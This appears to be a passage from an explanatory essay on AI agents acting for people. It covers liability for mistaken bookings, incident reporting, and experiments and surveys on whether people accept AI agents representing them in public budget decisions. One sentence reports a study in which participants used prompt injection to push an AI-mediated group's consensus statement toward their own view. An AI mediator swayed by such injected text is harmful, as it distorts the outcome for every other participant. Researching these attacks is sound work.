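Suppose one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the customer $840, an average loss of 84 cents per booking. The provider could make its agent ask before buying anything nonrefundable. This would cost the provider 20 cents per booking, because some customers would give up, but it would prevent half the losses, saving customers an average of 42 cents per booking.

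Adding the question costs the provider 20 cents per booking and prevents 42 cents of harm. Under strict liability, the provider would therefore gain 22 cents per booking by adding it, as long as every affected customer claimed. A negligence rule could have the same effect, because a court might well decide that a company is careless if it leaves the question out. But if only one affected customer in ten claims, the question saves the provider 4.2 cents in compensation, and under either rule it would be cheaper to leave it out and compensate the few who claim.

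Strict liability helps customers more because they don't have to prove carelessness with evidence that the provider probably holds. It might also make customers less careful. If Ana knew she would always get her money back, she would have less reason to check the dates. The rule could make her cover the first $50 of any loss, or all of it if she had typed the wrong dates herself.

Clear rules would also make the risk easier to insure, as Wagman points out. An insurer can spread the cost of ordinary mistakes across many customers, but mistakes by AI agents may not happen independently. One faulty update could make a million agents misread dates in the same week. Insurers would need a way to limit such losses and data on how often agents fail.

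Incident reports could provide that data. Ana's booking looks like bad luck, but 400 similar complaints in the week after an update would suggest that the update was faulty. A regulator could then ask for a correction before more people lost money. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this duty focuses on harms such as death, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. A scheme for shopping agents would also need to cover small losses, perhaps through monthly totals so that companies don't have to report each wrong booking separately.

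Providers may hide incidents if customers can use incident reports to sue them. Regulators could keep the reports confidential, but then Ana might never learn that hundreds of people had the same problem. Regulators could instead publish the number and type of incidents for each provider, without customers' details. Ana could use these figures to choose an agent, and a court could use them to judge whether the provider should have known about the fault.

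For a loss of $840, automatic compensation would probably help Ana more than a right to sue. The provider could refund her whenever the log shows that the agent broke a written condition, such as "refundable only". If the hotel had seen that condition and ignored it, the provider could then recover the money from the hotel.

It would be harder to decide who should pay if the agent had booked a refundable room in the wrong week and Ana had noticed only after the cancellation deadline. Even if she should have checked the confirmation, there is good reason for the provider to bear most of the loss, because it can train every copy of its agent to look for a newer email, while Ana can check only her own booking. This assumes that Ana hadn't confirmed the wrong dates herself.

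## Whether people accept being represented by an AI agent

People may not want an AI agent to speak for them when their town sets its budget, even if the agent's provider refunds every mistaken booking. In November 2026, Anthis and colleagues published an experiment on how people react to being represented this way. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses in advance.

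### Three ways of taking part

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, which left 746. Each participant went through three processes in a random order, each on a different AI policy topic, such as deepfakes or privacy. Every process ended with a budget divided among four priorities.

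In the direct process, the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents, each playing an invented person. The Policy Writer, the neutral model from the simulated experiments, drafted the budget. In the second process, an agent asked the participant how to divide the money, asked two follow-up questions, and then argued on the participant's behalf in a similar chat. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

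At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.6 for the direct process, 6.9 for having an agent, and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues had predicted this order.

The agents were instructed not to accept or reject proposals for the participant, and not to invent opinions for someone who had given few. Participants were therefore judging a spokesperson rather than a proxy that could commit them to anything.

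### What the 68 per cent means

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and the direct process, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The calculation is:

share closed = (agent − single AI) / (direct − single AI)

A share of 0 per cent would mean that people liked having an agent no more than using the single AI, and 100 per cent would mean they liked it as much as speaking for themselves. With the averages above, the share is 0.8/1.5, or about 53 per cent. The 68 per cent comes from a different measure, a questionnaire that participants answered after each process. It asked, for example, whether the process was pleasant to use and whether they would recommend it to a friend.

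The table compares all four measures. The leads are in standard deviations and rounded, so the shares are approximate.

| Measure | Agent's lead over single AI | Direct process's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire afterwards | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison from 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
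| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The order is the same on every measure, but the highest of the three satisfaction figures is only 68 per cent. The 82 per cent means that the agents' average fairness rating was most of the way from the single AI's to the direct process's, not that 82 per cent of people thought the agents were fair. The remaining difference between the agents and the direct process was not statistically significant, so people may have considered them equally fair.

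The direct process is also an unusual benchmark, because the participant was the only human in the chat, so the result doesn't show that having an agent is 68 per cent as satisfying as a town meeting. Having only one human made the process easier to compare with the others, but some people found it hard to keep up with the AI agents. A slower conversation with neighbours might have been more satisfying, or less so if the neighbours were rude. When the researchers asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried, they split about evenly.

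The other end of the scale is also unusual, because the single AI interviewed people before it wrote anything, while most people have no say in most public budgets. All three processes might do well compared with having no say.

### What people missed when an agent spoke for them

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But perceived accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and having an agent speak for them. If this holds elsewhere, agents that predict people's views better won't necessarily make people happier about being represented. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", which a more accurate agent wouldn't fix.

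The researchers randomly varied how cooperative each agent was. People with less cooperative agents, which pushed harder for them, had a stronger preference for being represented over speaking for themselves. So did people who saw their agent as more humanlike, which is a little worrying because a provider could make its agent seem more human without improving how it represents anyone.

About 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate the process. Gudiño-Rosero studied one form of manipulation, in which a participant uses prompt injection to push a group's consensus statement toward their own view. How well these attacks worked varied with how the group's opinions were divided and with the attacker's rhetoric.

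### AI that helps people decide and AI that decides for them

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Between 1,007 and 1,040 people answered each question for which it reports a number. The table paraphrases some of the questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How should community decisions be made? | 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI explaining the issues, 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to do so |
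| Would a personalised AI report on how a decision affects your household make you more likely to take part? | 77.2% said yes |
| What would you be comfortable having an AI do? | 30.6% said generate their arguments, 26.6% represent their arguments, and 9.5% attend a meeting in their place |
| If AI decided more accurately than humans, what should it still never do? | 70.6% said set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said decide the rules everyone lives under |

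Few people wanted a human to decide for them either, so they seem to object more to handing over the decision than to AI itself. They also distinguished between thinking an AI would decide well and wanting it to decide. In the same survey, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only about a tenth as many wanted an AI to make community decisions for them.

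The Collective Intelligence Project calls the two roles for AI "democratic empowerment" and "democratic surrender". These labels are hardly neutral, and the organisation accepts that the boundary between the roles isn't absolute. An AI that writes a report on how a new tram line would affect Chi's household leaves the decision to him but chooses which effects to mention. The 77.2 per cent figure also reflects only what people expect they would do, and many who say they would go to a meeting if they were better informed will presumably still stay at home.

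The sample came from Prolific and was young, urban and used to the internet, with 67 per cent of participants under 35. It averaged 16 people per country, far too few to compare countries. The organisation describes the survey as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

People want similar control over agents that run private errands. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in an earlier round, about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if that makes them slower. Participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were also more open to independent agents if they could require final approval. Although Meta sells agents, its findings agree with those of the Collective Intelligence Project, which doesn't sell them.

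Only 9.5 per cent would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting, while people in the experiment gave their agents 6.9 out of 10. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions differ and the experiment's participants had just tried an agent in an exercise with no real budget at stake. People might become more comfortable after using an agent, or less comfortable once a decision affected their street, but neither study can show whether either would happen.

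### The case for political proxies

Supporters of political proxies want AI agents to act for citizens in public decisions, not only speak for them in a chat. They argue first that people could take part in many more decisions. *Habermolt* points out that electing representatives lets large groups make decisions, but the representatives then decide in people's place. AI mediators don't remove this limit on participation, because participants still have to read, write and come back. An agent could take part while the person it represents is at work.

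*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of questions. Suppose a town asked its residents 300 questions a year and each took half an hour to understand. A resident who studied them all would need 150 hours. If an agent could answer 280 of them from information it already had and needed two minutes of the resident's time for each of the other 20, the resident would need 40 minutes.

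The second argument is that people could make finer choices. An election offers voters bundles of policies. Three yes-or-no issues give eight possible combinations, and two candidates can offer at most two of them, so a voter who prefers one of the other six has to give something up. In the Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero describes, volunteers instead chose between pairs drawn from 67 separate proposals. A proxy could also express conditions that a ballot can't, such as support for a tram line only if bus fares don't rise.

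Proxies might also make participation more equal. Poorer people vote less often in many places, and people who work long hours can rarely attend public meetings. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay that imagines settlers designing a government from scratch, suggests that AI representatives could guarantee every voter equal bargaining power. That is too optimistic if people bring their own agents, because in simulated discussions even the length of an agent's messages affected its influence.

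The essay also describes a more modest role, an adviser that helps people work out what they want. Someone who wants both lower taxes and better schools may never have had to choose between them. An adviser could explain what each would mean giving up, ask which matters more, and leave the voting to its user. The Collective Intelligence Project's respondents would probably prefer this version, but it saves less time.

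### What people lose by staying away

Even supporters writing in AI Frontiers worry that people who leave politics to their AI proxies could lose the ability to take part themselves. People form many of their political preferences by arguing with others, so an agent can't discover a complete set beforehand. Someone who only receives the result misses that process.

In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants stated their preferred budgets before and after each process. Their preferences changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them, a small but statistically significant difference. This may suggest that people can learn nearly as much through an agent.

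However, these participants followed the discussion and rated it after every round, whereas a busy resident would be absent. A change in someone's budget also doesn't necessarily show learning. A good argument may have persuaded them, or they may have copied the latest draft, or they might have given a slightly different answer the second time anyway. A comparison with people who saw only the final budget would be much closer to how proxies would work in practice.

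### Politics as organisation and conflict

In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that much research on AI and democracy treats politics as a matter of collecting opinions or reasoning politely about the common good. In their view, politics is mainly a continuing competition for power between organised groups, and people develop their interests inside those groups. Those who lose a vote accept the result partly because they expect a reasonable chance of winning later. A discussion that ends with one good compromise doesn't give them that chance.

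Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care centres and rural groups. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and parts of its rural base supported the decision. Its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another face to face, and after difficult talks the coalition stayed together. In 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-vote majority in the state senate.

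If every member had sent an agent to those talks, the agents could have accurately reported that the members disagreed about abortion, and might have concluded that the coalition had no shared position. But the members were also committed to one another. They had built that commitment by meeting, and they renegotiated it during the talks. An agent could record the commitment once it existed, but it is hard to see how agents could have created it while the members stayed at home.

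A dispute over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States shows how long this can take. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about the algorithm, and patients and donor families joined later. The participants took ten years to reach a compromise most of them could accept. Agents might have found a similar formula in an afternoon, but people who hadn't taken part in the debate might have been much less willing to accept it.

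In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell draws on Pitkin to compare a representative sample of citizens to a map. A good map gives accurate information about a country, but nobody has authorised it to act or can hold it to account. This is a strong objection to replacing citizens with simulated ones. It applies less to Ben's agent, because Ben chose it and can question or dismiss it. But if a council collected the views of 5,000 such agents and remained free to ignore them, it would in effect be running an opinion poll.

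### Extending participation without replacing it

Supporters can reply that people already leave most decisions to others. AI Frontiers gives the example of parents who care deeply about their children's education but have no time to read the textbooks, let alone influence which ones the school uses. Without an agent, these parents would have no say in the choice, rather than ten years of debate about it with other parents.

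This reply also partly answers Farrell and Han, who accept that ISAIAH is unusual and that many political groups have become hollow. Someone who belongs to no political group doesn't lose one by using an agent, but they might lose the reason to join one if the agent makes them feel that they have already done their part.

Proxies are therefore most promising for decisions that people would otherwise miss. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation, and AI Frontiers suggests that a proxy could ask people to vote for themselves on the issues they care about most. This works only if the agent recognises those issues and people respond when it asks. On Habermolt, few users ever corrected what their agents had written.

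An agent could also bring the discussion back to its principal. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues found that people felt they had learned much more when they could see and hear the experiences behind other people's views. A proxy could do something similar by sending Chi the best argument against his position before it votes. But the proxy was meant to save Chi time, and reading and thinking about these arguments would take time. He couldn't do it for 300 decisions a year, so he would have to choose a few that deserve it.

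Groups could use agents too. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records and had agents from the same party deliberate. The aim was to see whether their joint statements would include more of the party's internal views than its official communications did. A tenants' association could draft a position the same way, and its members could then debate the draft at a meeting. Farrell and Han are open to such uses and suggest that tools like the Habermas Machine might help a group find common purpose.

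In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7 per cent of people said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. AI agents can't fix this, because they can't make a council listen. Officials who ignore 50 residents at a meeting can just as easily ignore 5,000 agents, and they might cancel the meeting and cite the agents as proof of consultation.

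A town could test whether agents add to residents' own participation or replace it. It could offer agents to a random half of its residents, then count how many people in each half attended meetings, contacted councillors or voted over the next two years. If the half offered agents did less of this, the town would have to decide whether the agents' contributions made up for it.

### Perceived fairness and actual fairness

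A process can feel fair to people without giving their interests fair weight. To measure perceived fairness, Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they had influenced the outcome of each process, and whether the process was consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information and ethical. Someone who has been through a process once can say whether they felt they influenced the outcome, but can hardly know whether the process treats everyone consistently.

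The experiment is therefore good evidence about perceived fairness, at least among Americans who do online studies, but weak evidence about actual fairness. The agents differed randomly in cooperativeness, and less cooperative agents had more influence in the researchers' simulations, so some participants probably had an advantage that no participant had chosen or could see. Similarly, people in Project Deal rated deals made by weaker and stronger agents as equally fair, although the weaker agents got worse prices.

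The Collective Intelligence Project's survey measures what people expect to accept. A town could use it to learn in advance whether residents would resent sending agents to meetings in their place. It can't show whether those agents would weigh the residents' interests fairly, and even a perfectly fair procedure might be unpopular.

Researchers could test directly whether people who feel fairly represented actually are. Anthis and colleagues recorded what each participant wanted before the discussion, what the group decided, and how much influence the participant felt they had. If participants who felt more influential didn't get budgets closer to what they wanted than other participants did, their ratings would be a poor guide to their real influence. A stricter experiment would give some people an agent that argued for a stranger's preferences, and tell them only afterwards. If their fairness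 ratings were as high as everyone else's, a town shouldn't rely on such ratings to check its own agents.

Legitimacy depends both on whether people accept a decision and on whether the process has a right to bind them. People may accept a decision because they trust the process, but its right to bind them also depends on who authorised it and who can overturn it. Ben can authorise his own agent, but he can't authorise a system in which agents set the budget for neighbours who refused to use one. A town that wanted such a system could first hold an ordinary vote on it, in which residents cast their own votes, and have the system expire after two years unless voters renewed it.
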